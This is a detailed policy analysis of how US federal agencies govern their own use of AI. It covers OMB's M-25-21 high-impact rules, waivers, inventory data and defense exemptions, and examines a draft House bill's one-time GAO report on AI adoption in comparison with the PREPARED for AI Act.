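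Contracts matter because contractors helped develop 72% of the fully deployed AI uses for which agencies gave this information, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by Brookings, a Washington think tank. M-25-21 recommends that contracts preserve the government's rights to its data, avoid dependence on one vendor, and keep vendors from training their commercial products on that data without permission.

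OMB has since added M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which concerns the large language models that agencies acquire. In early July 2026, the White House list of OMB memoranda showed no replacement for any of the three.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's shared purchasing, wrote AI rules for its own contracts in the fall. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency issued them as a deviation from its existing regulation so it could use them before finishing a formal rulemaking. The rules took effect on October 19, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.

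### What counts as high-impact AI

The strictest rules in M-25-21 apply only to high-impact AI. A system is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, privacy, health, safety, or access to jobs, housing, credit or government services.

M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for decisions in any of 15 categories. These include medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects, immigration risk assessments, federal hiring and decisions on government benefits. An agency can overcome the presumption if an official explains in writing to the chief AI officer why the system does not meet the definition of high-impact AI. The agency must publish a summary of that decision but does not need OMB's approval for the decision.

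The Biden administration's rules covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. M-25-21 uses a narrower test, under which AI must be a principal basis for the decision. A system can count as high-impact even when a person oversees the decision. But M-25-21 also notes that AI can play a part in a high-impact decision without being a principal basis for it, which gives agencies room to exclude systems that only advise.

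In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, told agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact, as Alder (2026) reported in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*. OPM reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and the AI's logic before adopting its work provides a separate justification for the decision. Under this reading, agencies could use software to assess candidates and recommend whom to hire without an impact assessment.

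OPM's reasoning depends on officials having time to review the software's output independently. An Agriculture Department technology official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If reviewers can only skim the output, the software's recommendation becomes the basis for the decision, even though the agency may have classified it as only support.

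Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, argued in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the test should instead be whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would be easier to apply and harder to avoid. It would also cover some minor tools, such as one that sorts incoming forms, though M-25-21 already lets agencies match their precautions to the risk.

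### A benefits decision, step by step

Suppose an agency wants to use AI to review disability benefit recipients and recommend whose payments should stop. Decisions about continued eligibility are on OMB's list, so the system is high-impact if its recommendation is a principal basis for stopping payments. The agency would add it to its inventory and apply the seven minimum practices in M-25-21.

The agency could start with a pilot, which is exempt from the minimum practices if it is small and short and the chief AI officer certifies it. The agency should still apply them where it can. Where possible, beneficiaries must be able to choose whether to take part.

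The agency would have to test the system under conditions that reflect the real caseload before using it fully. If the vendor would not share its code or data, the agency could submit sample cases and check the answers. For example, it might run the AI on old files and compare its recommendations with the outcomes after appeal.

The agency would then complete an impact assessment, which must describe the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, its costs, and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. An official then signs it to accept the risk. The reviewer can identify problems but has no veto, and M-25-21 does not require anyone outside the agency to review the assessment.

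Once the system was running, the agency would have four continuing duties toward its staff and the public:

- **Training:** caseworkers need to know how to interpret the AI's recommendations and when to distrust them.
- **Human oversight:** someone must be able to intervene, and where practicable the system needs a fail-safe. The agency could keep paying the benefit until a caseworker confirms the decision.
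- **Appeals:** a person who loses the benefit must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate." An existing appeals process can serve for this.
- **Feedback:** beneficiaries and caseworkers must have a way to comment on the system, where appropriate.

The seventh practice is monitoring. A change in medical forms or eligibility rules could make a system less accurate even if its software stayed the same, so the agency would have to keep testing it and fix any problems.

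None of the seven practices requires the agency to tell the beneficiary that AI was involved. This weakens the right to appeal, because someone who doesn't know that software flagged the case is unlikely to ask whether it misread a medical record. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a beneficiary could use any appeals the benefit program provides but could not sue the agency just for skipping the impact assessment.

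### Waivers and the duty to stop

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that their high-impact systems met the minimum practices. An agency must safely stop using any system that does not comply.

The main exception is a waiver granted by the agency's chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision. The officer must determine in writing that meeting a requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Each waiver must be for a specific system. The officer must report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

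These conditions are fairly strict, but M-25-21 provides no penalty for ignoring them. It relies on reports to OMB, public disclosure and the agency's own willingness to shut a system down. During the drafting of the Biden-era rules, commenters had asked for consequences for agencies that failed to comply (OMB, 2024).

*What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a September 2026 directive broadened the power of the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) chief AI officer. The officer can now waive any of the department's AI requirements, including its bans on certain uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, objected that a waiver would need no independent review or public notice and would have no expiration date.

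A waiver under the directive must be consistent with governmentwide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply when DHS waives any of the seven minimum practices. The surveillance ban is less secure because M-25-21 has no list of prohibited uses. The ban therefore depends on DHS's own policy and any other laws that apply to a particular program.

### What Congress requires, and until when

Two laws underlie OMB's rules. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue a memorandum on agencies' use and purchase of AI, and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires the inventories. Both appear in notes to the U.S. Code title *Public Buildings, Property, and Works*. The table separates what the laws require from what OMB has added.

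| Duty | Basis | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| OMB guidance on AI, and agencies' public plans for following it | 2020 act | Plans continue every two years until 2036, under M-25-21 |
| GSA's AI Center of Excellence, which helps agencies adopt AI | 2020 act | Lapsed December 27, 2025 |
| OMB safeguards for AI contracts | 2022 act | December 23, 2027 |
| Agency inventories of AI uses | 2022 act | By about February 21, 2028 |
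| Chief AI officers, the high-impact category, minimum practices, waivers and the duty to stop | M-25-21 | Whenever OMB changes or withdraws them |

The end date for the inventory requirement is approximate because the five-year period can be counted from two points. Congress gave OMB 60 days after enactment to make agencies prepare inventories, and required it to keep doing so "continuously thereafter for a period of 5 years." That period ends in December 2027 if it starts at enactment, or in February 2028 if it starts after the 60 days.

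A president can't cancel the requirement for OMB guidance without Congress, but can have OMB change most of what the guidance contains. The 2020 act does not prescribe the seven minimum practices or require an agency to stop using a system that doesn't meet them, so a future memorandum could omit both. OMB chose to make only modest changes when the administration changed in 2025.

The contract provision has somewhat more substance. It requires OMB to develop a method for ensuring that AI contracts protect privacy, civil rights and government data, and to update that method at least every two years. The 2022 act also required DHS to write policies that fully consider how its AI affects privacy and civil rights. That requirement does not expire, but it lets the department decide which safeguards to adopt.

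If the inventory provision lapsed, agencies would still have to publish inventories under M-25-21 and Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in December 2020. A president could then end the inventories without Congress, and Section 122 of the draft would not prevent this. If the draft became law on January 1, 2027, GAO's report on agencies' adoption of AI would be due a year later, just as the statutory requirement for the inventories expired.

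### What the inventories show

Federal agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, nearly 70% more than for 2024 and five times as many as for 2023. The total includes planned systems, pilots and retired systems. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage were pilots or at an earlier stage, so far fewer systems are in regular operation. Forty-one agencies reported uses, but large agencies accounted for 76% of the total.

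The growth figure overstates how quickly agencies adopted AI. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started including research and development in its reporting and had not changed its actual use of AI. Without NASA, the governmentwide increase would have been about 50%. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still reported the most uses, 447, up from 271 the year before, according to Government Executive (2026).

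In 2025, agencies marked 445 uses as high-impact, or 12.3% of the total. In 2024, 351 uses, or 16.5%, were in the corresponding Biden-era categories. The share fell partly because NASA, which has only one high-impact use, added hundreds of research projects. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%.

The narrower definition explains some of the rest. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 85% of those previously marked as affecting rights or safety were still marked high-impact. Agencies downgraded 32, including nine that the Justice Department used in law enforcement. They justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses became high-impact for the first time.

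Another 110 uses fell into categories that OMB presumes are high-impact, but the agencies decided they were not. If all of them had counted as high-impact, the high-impact share would have been about 15%, close to the 2024 figure. Some of these decisions were probably right. But agencies decide for themselves whether the systems they want to use need the extra safeguards, and such a large group of exceptions deserves an outside check.

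The inventories also leave out a lot of everyday use. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies certify that they use common commercial AI products without listing each use, unless the use is high-impact. According to an OMB official, more than three-quarters of the larger agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. A single certification can therefore cover chatbot use by thousands of employees.

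Brookings also notes that the inventories leave out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting program. Unlike in earlier years, OMB did not publish its instructions for the 2025 inventories, so outsiders had to rely on a copy that FedScoop obtained.

### The April 2026 deadline

According to Brookings, more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some required risk management information. A blank entry does not prove that an agency skipped a safeguard, and agencies began publishing the inventories in January, before the deadline. But some updates from around April 3 still showed unfinished work.

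The Department of Veterans Affairs, which had more high-impact uses than any other agency, made the most visible progress. Its 90 deployed high-impact uses include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. The department filled in the compliance information for these uses and retired four others or returned them to development, which is roughly how OMB's rule should work.

Other results were mixed, as FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found after contacting 28 agencies:

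| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use |
| NASA | Claimed proper safeguards for its one high-impact use, but had not completed an independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; two others had no information about appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
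| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| Commerce, DHS, HHS, Justice and Transportation | Had posted no updated inventory |

The Energy Department's two reclassified uses were Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. General office assistants may well not be high-impact, so the original label might have been too cautious. But reclassification is also the easiest way to meet a compliance deadline, because it removes the requirements without changing the system.

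The missing updates are more worrying because of the agencies involved. DHS agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and search a database for biometric matches. At the Justice Department, the FBI had not completed an impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses by early 2026, MeriTalk reported. A partial shutdown had limited DHS's operations for more than 50 days, but agencies had known about the deadline for a year. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, had not posted an update either.

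Without those updates, the public could not tell whether the agencies had added the safeguards, issued waivers or kept using systems that OMB's rule required them to stop using.

### Defense and intelligence systems

Different rules apply to much of the government's most dangerous AI. M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes many military and intelligence systems. It also treats the Defense Department and intelligence agencies differently from civilian agencies.

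| Type of system | OMB's minimum practices | Public list of individual uses |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency system | Required if high-impact | Required |
| National security system at any agency | Not required | Not required |
| Other Defense Department system | Required if high-impact | Not required |
| Other intelligence agency system | Encouraged | Not required |

An AI system that helped the Defense Department choose civilian employees could therefore need an impact assessment, even though the department would not have to list it publicly. If the department waived one of the minimum practices for that system, it would have to publish a summary. M-25-21 would not normally cover a targeting system.

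Trump changed the AI policy for national security systems on June 5, 2026, a day after the draft came out. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a Biden memorandum from October 2024 and ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It requires them to test their systems for reliability and security and bars the use of AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for compliance.

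NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, which they must report to the president's science and national security advisers.

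The memorandum left many of the detailed rules for later. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for these systems, had until September 3 to issue a policy on governing AI in them. The policy was to match civilian rules such as M-25-21 as closely as possible, but only "to the extent appropriate." The Defense Department had the same deadline to update its directive on autonomous weapons, and the White House was to add a classified annex.

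The privacy advocacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), called the memorandum's references to constitutional rights and privacy lip service. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), thought the update on autonomous weapons could radically change the American approach to warfare with AI. When both pieces were published, nobody had yet written the rules on which the memorandum's main effects would depend.

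Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a detailed public inventory could reveal military capabilities. But the exemptions mean that the public learns about major uses mostly from the press. For example, The Wall Street Journal reported that the Defense Department had used Anthropic's Claude to help with the attack on Venezuela and the capture of Nicolás Maduro, a use that no public inventory had to list. NSPM-11 calls for reporting requirements in the new policy on national security systems, but it does not require agencies to publish any of those reports.

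## The one-time GAO report on federal AI adoption

OMB's rules let each agency decide which of its AI systems need extra safeguards, so an outside check would be valuable, and GAO is the obvious body to do it. Section 122 of the draft would require a single GAO report on federal AI, mainly about obstacles to innovation. GAO would not have to look at errors, rights, security or cost in agencies' use of AI. It could already do the whole study without a new law.

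### What the report would have to cover

The Comptroller General would have a year from enactment to send the report to Congress. The draft lists its required contents in five paragraphs:

| Paragraph | What GAO would report | What GAO could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | Examples of federal laws, regulations and voluntary standards that directly affect AI innovation, including companies' ability to compete | What those laws and standards protect |
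| (2) | An evaluation of the government's progress in adopting AI and using it to improve services | Whether agencies follow the existing rules on AI |
| (3) | An evaluation, with examples, of AI helping agencies serve the public and fight fraud, and ways to use it more | Cases in which AI made a service worse |
| (4) | Examples of energy and infrastructure laws that "unduly burden" AI systems | The reasons for those laws |
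| (5) | Recommendations to increase the rate of AI innovation | Recommendations to make agencies' AI safer, fairer or cheaper |

Paragraphs (1) and (4) require only examples, so GAO could choose a few laws without surveying them all. The words "directly affect" in paragraph (1) cover laws that help AI companies as well as laws that slow them down. Michele Hujber, writing for SSTI, a nonprofit that promotes technology-based economic development, described the section as making GAO responsible for "guarding AI innovation." This captures the section's purpose, though its wording is slightly broader.

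The voluntary standards in paragraph (1) include those that the federal government helped develop, so the report would cover CAISI's guidelines. GAO could end up examining whether the guidelines hold companies back, but it would not have to examine whether they make AI systems more secure.

Paragraph (4) has little to do with how agencies use AI. It presumably concerns matters such as permits for data centers and power lines. GAO would have to judge which burdens are excessive, and the draft gives it no test for doing so.

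Paragraphs (2) and (3) cover government adoption. Both call for an evaluation, but the draft doesn't define a measure of success. Counting AI uses would be easiest but could mislead, since NASA's count rose more than twentyfold in a year without any change in its actual use. It would be more informative to compare how long veterans waited for decisions on their claims, and how often those decisions were right, before and after AI was introduced.

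Fraud detection shows what GAO could miss if it kept to the text. Suppose an agency uses AI to screen a million benefit claims, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. The system catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones:

| | Claims | Flagged by the system |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Honest | 990,000 | 19,800 |

The 9,000 catches would make a good example for paragraph (3). But more than two-thirds of the people flagged would be honest, and some might wait months for their money. GAO could recommend wider use of the system without mentioning these honest claimants. A recommendation to fix or suspend the system would not fit paragraph (5), unless GAO argued that more reliable systems speed up innovation.

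The list is a minimum, so GAO could go beyond it. A careful auditor might look at errors under paragraph (2), reasoning that wrongly delaying benefits does not improve a service. GAO can also make other kinds of recommendations under its general powers. But it would have only a year to cover energy law, competition and the whole government's use of AI, so it would probably concentrate on what Congress had listed.

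### The heading and the word "accountability"

The heading of section 122 refers to the "identification of risks and obstacles relating to artificial intelligence and Federal agencies." The contents cover obstacles at length, but none of the five paragraphs mentions a risk.

The heading comes from the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, the Senate bill by Maria Cantwell and Todd Young that expired in January 2025. That bill also defined the report as one on impediments to innovation, but it would have required GAO to assess the challenges agencies face in enforcing the laws GAO identified. This requirement made the meaning of "obstacles" and "Federal agencies" clearer.

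Young and Cantwell's 2026 bill dropped the item on enforcement, added fraud, energy and infrastructure, and kept the heading. The draft lists the same five subjects in nearly the same words. Without the enforcement item, GAO would have to examine whether a law burdens innovation, but not whether an agency has too few experts to enforce it.

Both Senate bills put the section in a subtitle called "Identifying Regulatory Barriers to Innovation," which describes it better. Trahan's office called it "GAO Report on Regulatory Impediments to AI Innovation" in its summary. The sponsors therefore presented it as a study of regulatory barriers, not of risk.

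FedScoop's article uses both "accountability" and "oversight," but "oversight" fits better because GAO has a stricter idea of accountability. Its 2021 framework for AI in government programs has four principles: governance (who is responsible for a system), data (how good the system's data is), performance (whether it works) and monitoring (whether anyone keeps checking it). Section 122 covers only part of the performance principle.

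### GAO's access to records

GAO already has broad rights to information from agencies. Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, each agency must give the Comptroller General the information he or she requires about its duties, activities and finances. Suppose an agency refused to hand over accuracy tests for its fraud system. GAO would proceed as follows:

1. The Comptroller General writes to the head of the agency, who has 20 days to respond and explain the refusal.
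2. If GAO still has not seen the tests, it can report the refusal to the president, the OMB director, the attorney general, the agency head and Congress.
3. After another 20 days, GAO can sue in the federal district court in Washington. An official who disobeys the court's order risks punishment for contempt.

GAO can also subpoena records from a private company if a law or agreement gives GAO a right to them. This could help GAO review an agency's AI, because the agency's contractor may hold the test results.

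GAO cannot, however, sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The president or the OMB director can also block a suit over certain internal or law enforcement records by certifying that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations. OMB writes the rules for agencies' AI, so its director could in some cases keep GAO from obtaining evidence about how well those rules work.

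Lawsuits are also of little use when officials won't talk, because the court procedure covers records and does not provide for interviews. During a GAO review in 2025, officials at OMB and OSTP declined to meet the auditors, although OSTP later sent written comments. An explicit order from Congress might make officials more willing to cooperate, but section 122 would give GAO no new way to compel them.

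GAO's independence from the administration is a great advantage over CAISI. The commerce secretary cannot redirect GAO, and FedScoop reported in May 2026 that the agency had warded off an attempt by the Department of Government Efficiency to set up a team inside it. Orice W. Brown was GAO's acting head at the time.

### What happens to its recommendations

GAO cannot make an agency follow its recommendations. Under the *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, the Comptroller General can sue to make the executive branch release money that it has unlawfully withheld, but GAO has no similar remedy when an agency ignores a recommendation, and section 122 would not create one.

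Still, agencies eventually adopt most of GAO's recommendations. By January 2026 they had implemented 77% of those GAO had made five years earlier, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress. Congress has a similar record. Nearly a quarter of the more than 1,150 recommendations GAO has made to it since 2000 were unresolved in April 2026, according to FEDmanager.

Progress on AI has been much slower. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations on AI to 19 agencies. By July 2025, three agencies had implemented four of them. This rate is not directly comparable to the five-year rate because it covers only 19 months, during which OMB issued new rules on agencies' AI and then replaced them. But five years is a long time in AI. If the draft became law in January 2027 and GAO reported a year later, agencies would reach the five-year mark in January 2033, three years after the center's statute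 had expired.

### What GAO has already found

GAO has already studied federal AI several times. In December 2023, it reviewed whether agencies were meeting their legal duties on AI. Most had compiled an inventory of AI uses, but some of the data was incomplete or wrong. OMB had not issued the guidance that the 2020 law on government AI required, so agencies could not write the plans that were supposed to follow from it. GAO recommended that OMB issue guidance on both removing barriers to AI and preventing discrimination, which the 2020 law also treats together.

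GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (July 2025) looked at generative AI, which produces text, images or code. GAO compared the inventories of 11 agencies and found that their AI uses had nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Generative uses rose from 32 to 282, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors. That rise accounted for almost half of the total increase.

In September 2025, GAO published another report titled *Artificial Intelligence*, which listed federal AI requirements. GAO reviewed five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda and found 94 requirements that were still current and affected the whole government. It also found ten executive branch groups that oversee or advise on AI. GAO set out to describe the requirements, so it did not test whether agencies met them. Even so, the work took ten months, and Section 122 would allow only 12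 for a much larger subject.

GAO reported on AI purchasing in April 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) described the trade-offs agencies face, such as whether to direct a system's development themselves or let a vendor lead. According to GAO's plain-language summary, which the research blog beSpacific reproduced, some officials said in interviews that they could not easily get data scientists to evaluate contractors' proposals, and officials found AI costs hard to understand. The agencies did not regularly collect or share lessons from earlier purchases, and GAO recommended that they start.

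These obstacles to adoption come from a lack of skills and information, so a report on regulatory impediments could easily neglect them. Paragraph (3) would let GAO discuss them as "ways to increase" the use of AI, but an agency that can't judge a vendor's proposal also needs help rejecting bad systems.

A review that spring found that the Small Business Administration did not publish its first inventory of AI uses until March 2026, ExecutiveGov reported, although agencies have had to disclose those uses since 2020. GAO could document the delay but could not have published the inventory itself or penalized anyone.

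### What another report would add

The most valuable addition to GAO's existing work would be evidence of results. GAO has counted AI uses, listed the rules and examined purchasing. Paragraph (2) would have it evaluate whether AI has improved services across the whole government. Agencies' inventories are not enough for this, because they list systems but do not show whether people got faster or better decisions. If GAO measured results in a few large programs before and after they introduced AI, the report could be better than anything now available.

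The review of laws that affect private innovation would also be mostly new, because GAO's 94 requirements apply to the government, while paragraph (1) covers laws that affect companies. But GAO would have to do this review with the same auditors and in the same year as its evaluation of agencies, and the review would bring it into disputes over economic and energy policy.

The report might add nothing about safeguards, because Section 122 does not require GAO to make either of two checks that access to agency files would allow. GAO could review the reasoning behind a sample of the 110 uses that agencies had classified as not high-impact despite OMB's presumption. It could also check a sample of the many high-impact systems whose public entries lacked risk information.

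A single report would also soon be out of date. The July 2025 study used inventories for 2024, and agencies reported nearly 70% more AI uses the following year. A GAO report in January 2028 would probably use inventories for 2026 or early 2027. Congress would have to order another study to learn whether anything had changed, and by then the law requiring the inventories might have lapsed.

Congress could get a study of this kind without Section 122. GAO can evaluate federal programs on its own initiative, as it did in the September 2025 review, and must do so when either chamber orders it or a committee with jurisdiction requests it. Section 122 would add a legal deadline and require GAO to include the review of innovation law, but a committee could get most of the rest by requesting it from GAO.

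### A bill that would have bound agencies

The PREPARED for AI Act of 2024 was much more ambitious. Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced it that June with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee set out its terms in *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-Wide Deployment (PREPARED)* (2024). The bill would have made safeguards for agencies' AI a matter of law:

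| | Section 122 | PREPARED for AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| New duties for agencies | None | Classify risks, test high-risk AI before use and monitor it afterward |
| Contracts | Nothing | Required terms on data, testing and reporting of harm for high-risk AI |
| Banned uses | None | Reading emotions from faces, social scoring and some sorting of people by biometric data |
| GAO's subjects | Impediments to innovation, and progress in adoption | Whether agencies classify AI uses correctly, effects on federal workers and small businesses, and trends |
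| GAO reports | One | One a year on these subjects |

Many of these duties resemble the minimum practices in OMB's current memorandum. The main difference is that a president could not have withdrawn them without Congress. Agencies now classify their own AI, which is the weakest point in the present system, and GAO would also have checked those classifications in its yearly report.

The committee cited cases of harm to explain why the bill was needed. In one, it said, a Pashto-speaking Afghan refugee wrongly lost an asylum claim because an immigration court used an AI translation tool poorly trained in languages other than English. Section 122 would not require GAO to look for such cases, because paragraph (3) covers only instances in which AI helps agencies serve the public.

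Peters had to soften the bill to get it through committee. The original *PREPARED for AI Act* would have made the OMB director ensure that agencies carried out its requirements within a year. Under the committee's version, the director only had to "facilitate" this, through binding or nonbinding guidance. That version also focused the safeguards more on high-risk uses. Agencies would still have had legal duties, but OMB would have had less responsibility for making them comply.

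The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost $86 million over five years. Most of that would go to two pilot programs to buy and develop technology. Writing policies and reporting to Congress would cost only $9 million. The estimate has no separate line for testing individual AI systems, which could be expensive at an agency with dozens of them.

The committee approved the bill by eight votes to three in July 2024. All seven Republicans on the committee opposed it, three in person and four by proxy. Supporters outside Congress included the Center for Democracy & Technology, whose president praised the bill for "codifying transparency, risk evaluation, and other safeguards" in a statement the committee published. FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site, lists the bill's last action as placement on the Senate calendar on December 16, 2024. The bill expired when that Congress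 ended a few weeks later.

Other bills lie between these two designs. Peters's AI LEAD Act of 2023 was narrower than PREPARED and would have written agencies' chief AI officers into law. A Senate bill from the same year would have ordered only a GAO study, but one on "barriers and best practices" in the government's own use of AI. The term "best practices" leaves more room for safeguards than "impediments" does.

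### Is a light study enough?

There is a good case for the draft to place few new requirements on agencies. They already have 94 governmentwide AI requirements, and more could take staff away from testing systems to fill in forms. Slow adoption also harms people if AI can safely shorten the wait for a disability decision or stop a fraudulent payment. It is reasonable for Congress to find out which rules cause needless delay before it adds more.

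Congress could also rely on agencies' existing authorities instead of passing new laws specific to AI, an option listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. OMB can revise a memorandum much faster than Congress can amend a law, which is useful when the technology changes every few months. For example, a statute written for the AI systems of 2024 might have fit today's AI agents badly.

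A study is also easier to pass and costs little. GAO issued 671 products in fiscal 2025, so one more would add little to its workload. The opposition to PREPARED suggests that binding rules could have reduced Republican support for the draft. Committee jurisdiction may also have mattered, because Obernolte and Trahan sit on Energy and Commerce, while another House committee handles federal government management.

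These arguments justify a study, but they do not explain why it should be so one-sided. To find out which rules slow agencies down for no good reason, GAO would have to know what the rules achieve. If an impact assessment delayed a system by two months, for example, GAO could not judge whether the delay was worthwhile without knowing whether the assessment had uncovered a serious flaw.

The stronger objection is that agencies' main problem now is failing to act on the reports they already have. GAO told them in 2023 what they had failed to do, and most of its recommendations were still open in July 2025. The Small Business Administration took more than five years to publish a list. Agencies could leave a new set of recommendations open too, and these would not even be about compliance.

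The sponsors could fix much of this without new rules for agencies. They could add a paragraph requiring GAO to examine errors, costs and compliance with OMB's safeguards, including for a sample of systems that agencies had decided were not high-impact. They could also widen paragraph (5) to cover recommendations for safer and more effective use, and require the report every year. GAO would still have no power to enforce its findings, but an agency that classified a risky system as not high-impact would know that GAO might review the decision.

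## Other provisions that touch federal agencies' own use of AI

The GAO report on AI adoption is the main provision on the government's own use of AI, but the U.S. House draft has related clauses in all four titles. Most would offer agencies help or order a study. A few would bind agencies, mainly on side issues such as the data they release and the outsiders who work for them. No provision would create a general requirement that agencies test an AI system before using it, tell the public about it or stop using one that fails.

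| Section | Subject | Effect on agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 102 (duties N, O, U, W and Z) | The center's help and advice | Helps |
| 123 | A template for describing AI models | Helps |
| 401 | Shared facilities for testing AI | Helps |
| 422 | Prizes for AI that solves public problems | Helps |
| 141 | Government pressure on AI platforms over speech | Studies |
| 255 | Aid for workers displaced by AI | Studies |
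| 321 | Security of model weights and open-source software | Studies, though mostly companies |
| 252 | Job forecasts, with AI as an optional comparison | Binds if the Labor Department uses AI |
| 423 | Shared computing power for research | Helps, with conditions for users |
| 301 | Sharing of information on cyber threats | Binds one process at DHS |
| 421 | Government data for training AI | Binds agencies that prepare the data |
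| 432 | Outsiders doing AI work for agencies | Binds |

### Choosing a model with the center's help

Five of the center's 27 duties could help agencies that use AI. The center would:

- produce resources that agencies can use to evaluate AI systems for their own missions (N)
- hold meetings twice a year where agencies, companies and others share ways to build evaluations (O)
- examine how the government could use AI against fraud and other deceptive practices (U)
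- help agencies, companies and sometimes states develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI (W)
- advise the commerce secretary, the president and agencies on the safety and security of advanced AI (Z)

Suppose a benefits agency is choosing between two language models to summarize medical records for its caseworkers. It could use the center's resources to design a test on old case files that counts how often each model leaves out a diagnosis that affected the decision. The best practices might cover how many files to use and how to keep graders from knowing which model wrote a summary. At one of the meetings, staff could ask whether anyone else had tested the same models. They could also ask the center whether an applicant might plant instructions for the model in a medical record.

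Section 123 could make the first comparison easier. It would give NIST 180 days to start a pilot program on a standard template for describing AI models, with entries such as the developer's place of incorporation, the supported languages and the training data's end date. That date would matter to a benefits agency because a model trained before eligibility rules changed might apply the old ones. Vendors would not have to fill in the template, but an agency could ask for it when buying a model.

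The center would probably know more about some models than it could publish, since it tests unreleased models and would receive audit reports on the largest developers. Section 102's confidentiality clause does not clearly stop the center from sharing test results with an agency that is deciding what to buy. But the draft sets up no procedure for sharing them, and developers might supply fewer models for testing if they could lose a federal contract over a poor result.

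All five duties fall on the center's director, so an agency could ignore the resources, skip the meetings and buy a model that the center had advised against, without explaining why. OMB already requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, and they could do so with the center's methods or their own. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan also asked NIST for guidance to help agencies test AI, so duty (N) would mostly turn that request into a three-year legal duty.

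Duty (U) overlaps with the GAO report, and neither would require a count of the honest people whom a fraud detector wrongly flags.

### Testbeds that treat adoption as success

Section 401 would create a program of testbeds, which are controlled environments for trying out AI systems. The energy secretary and the head of NIST would have a year to set it up, in coordination with the National Science Foundation. National laboratories would work with public agencies and companies, giving priority to security weaknesses. Vendors could volunteer general-purpose models, and agents and robots built on them, for testing.

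An agency might have trouble seeing the results for a product it wanted to buy. Only the company and the program's staff could see information the company had marked confidential. Other agencies could get combined results with identifying details removed, but these would be of little use for choosing between two products, so the agency would have to ask the vendor for the product's results.

The program would have to measure its effect on "public and private sector integration and utilization" of AI, and its managers would have to evaluate how well it had encouraged that use. If a test showed that a system leaked personal data and an agency canceled its purchase, the testbed would have been useful but would have done badly by this measure. The managers could also count the serious flaws they found, though section 401 does not require them to.

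If the draft became law on January 1, 2027, the program would have to start by January 2028, and its evaluation would be due within three years of the start. The evaluation could therefore be due as late as January 2031, a year after the statute behind the center had ceased to be in effect, though the testbeds could continue until 2034. The first progress report on the testbeds would be due on the last day allowed for starting the program, so there might be little progress to report. The testbed sections authorize no money, and the Energy Department would normally charge other agencies for using its resources.

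Section 422 could also help agencies through prize competitions. The White House science office could choose subjects such as AI that modernizes outdated government software or AI that detects fentanyl at the border. Both are on a list of priorities that the competitions "may include," so neither is guaranteed.

### AI in the Labor Department's decisions

Section 255 would authorize $1 million for a study of how to help workers who lose their jobs to AI. One of its questions is how the Labor Department could use AI "to support adjudication" of petitions for aid, meaning to help decide who gets it. The draft does not require the researchers to consider whether the department should use AI for this, though they could still recommend against it.

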